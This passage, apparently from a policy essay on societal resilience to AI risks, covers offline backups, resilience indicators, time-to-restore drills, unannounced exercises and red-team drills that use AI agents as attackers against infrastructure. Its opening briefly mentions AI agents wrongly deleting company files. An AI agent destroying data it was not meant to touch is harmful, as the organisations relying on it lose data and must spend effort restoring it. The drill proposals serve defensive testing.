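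The accidents Jackson describes strengthen the case for some purchases, because they happen even if nobody attacks. In the example, offline backups cost 2 and save 1 in ordinary times. If AI agents wrongly deleted files often enough for backups to save another 1, backups would become strictly no-regrets. A government could check this fairly easily by asking companies how often they have had to restore data that an AI agent damaged.

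### Measuring whether it works

Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI risks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* still lists societal resilience, including incident response, as a research priority.

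One way to measure progress is to use indicators such as those proposed in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which cover how vulnerable a society is, how well it could cope with a shock and how well it is adapting. They include how quickly organisations install software patches, the size of medical stockpiles, and whether health emergency plans exist. In a trial on Australia, the indicators pointed to possible gaps in stockpiles and in the government's own cybersecurity. But the trial could not establish whether Australia was adequately prepared, because there was no baseline for how much resilience is enough.

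Indicators like these help identify gaps, but they mostly describe resources. A stockpile can be out of date, and nobody may have read the plan. It is better to measure what happens when something stops working.

The most direct measure is time to restore. A company shuts down a copy of its system, gives its engineers only the offline backups and records how long each essential service takes to return. The result can also be used to estimate *r*, the share of damage prevented, in the earlier calculations. If damage grows in proportion to the length of an outage, cutting the outage from ten days to seven prevents 30 per cent of the damage, the value used there. The company should report its slowest essential service as well as the average, because one missing service can keep a site closed, as when a hospital has working computers but no water.

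Days of independent operation are the number of days a service can run without outside power, internet or deliveries. The scarcest item sets the limit. A waterworks with fuel for 14 days, chemicals for 10 and enough trained staff to work by hand for 4 can run for only 4 days. British rules allow up to five days to restore all electricity demand after a total blackout, so some of its customers could be without water for a day. Hiring and training more staff would fix that, but storing more fuel would not help.

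Disruption to one service can also delay another. Bengio and colleagues cite Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after the storm, but flights still ran late because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Testing each service separately would miss such problems, so some drills should involve several at once.

Drills should be unannounced to the people whose response they test. Staff who know the date will charge the radios and cancel their holidays, so the drill won't show how prepared they normally are. A few people should know in advance so that they can stop the drill if it becomes dangerous, and no drill should cut the power to an operating theatre.

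Passing a few drills is weak evidence that a company is resilient. A company that passes ten surprise drills out of ten could still have a true failure rate as high as about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 30 passes, that upper limit falls to about 10 per cent. Few companies could afford 30 drills, but a regulator could combine the results from similar companies. It should publish the totals and keep the details of each weakness private until the company has fixed it.

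Drills can also test whether a defence works against both kinds of attacker. In half of them, the testers could act like a patient state that has held stolen passwords for years, and in the other half they could let an AI agent attack at full speed. They shouldn't tell the defenders which kind of attack they face. If a company recovers from one in two days and from the other in ten, its defence isn't attacker-neutral, and the government should fix the weaker side before it buys more of the same defence.

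The hardest test is to restore a service while the attacker is still trying to break it. In November 2018, DARPA had engineers restart a small isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while people carried out simulated cyberattacks on it. A similar exercise with one of the latest AI models as the attacker would show how much of *r* remains against an opponent that adapts, and it would cost very little compared with the equipment it tested.
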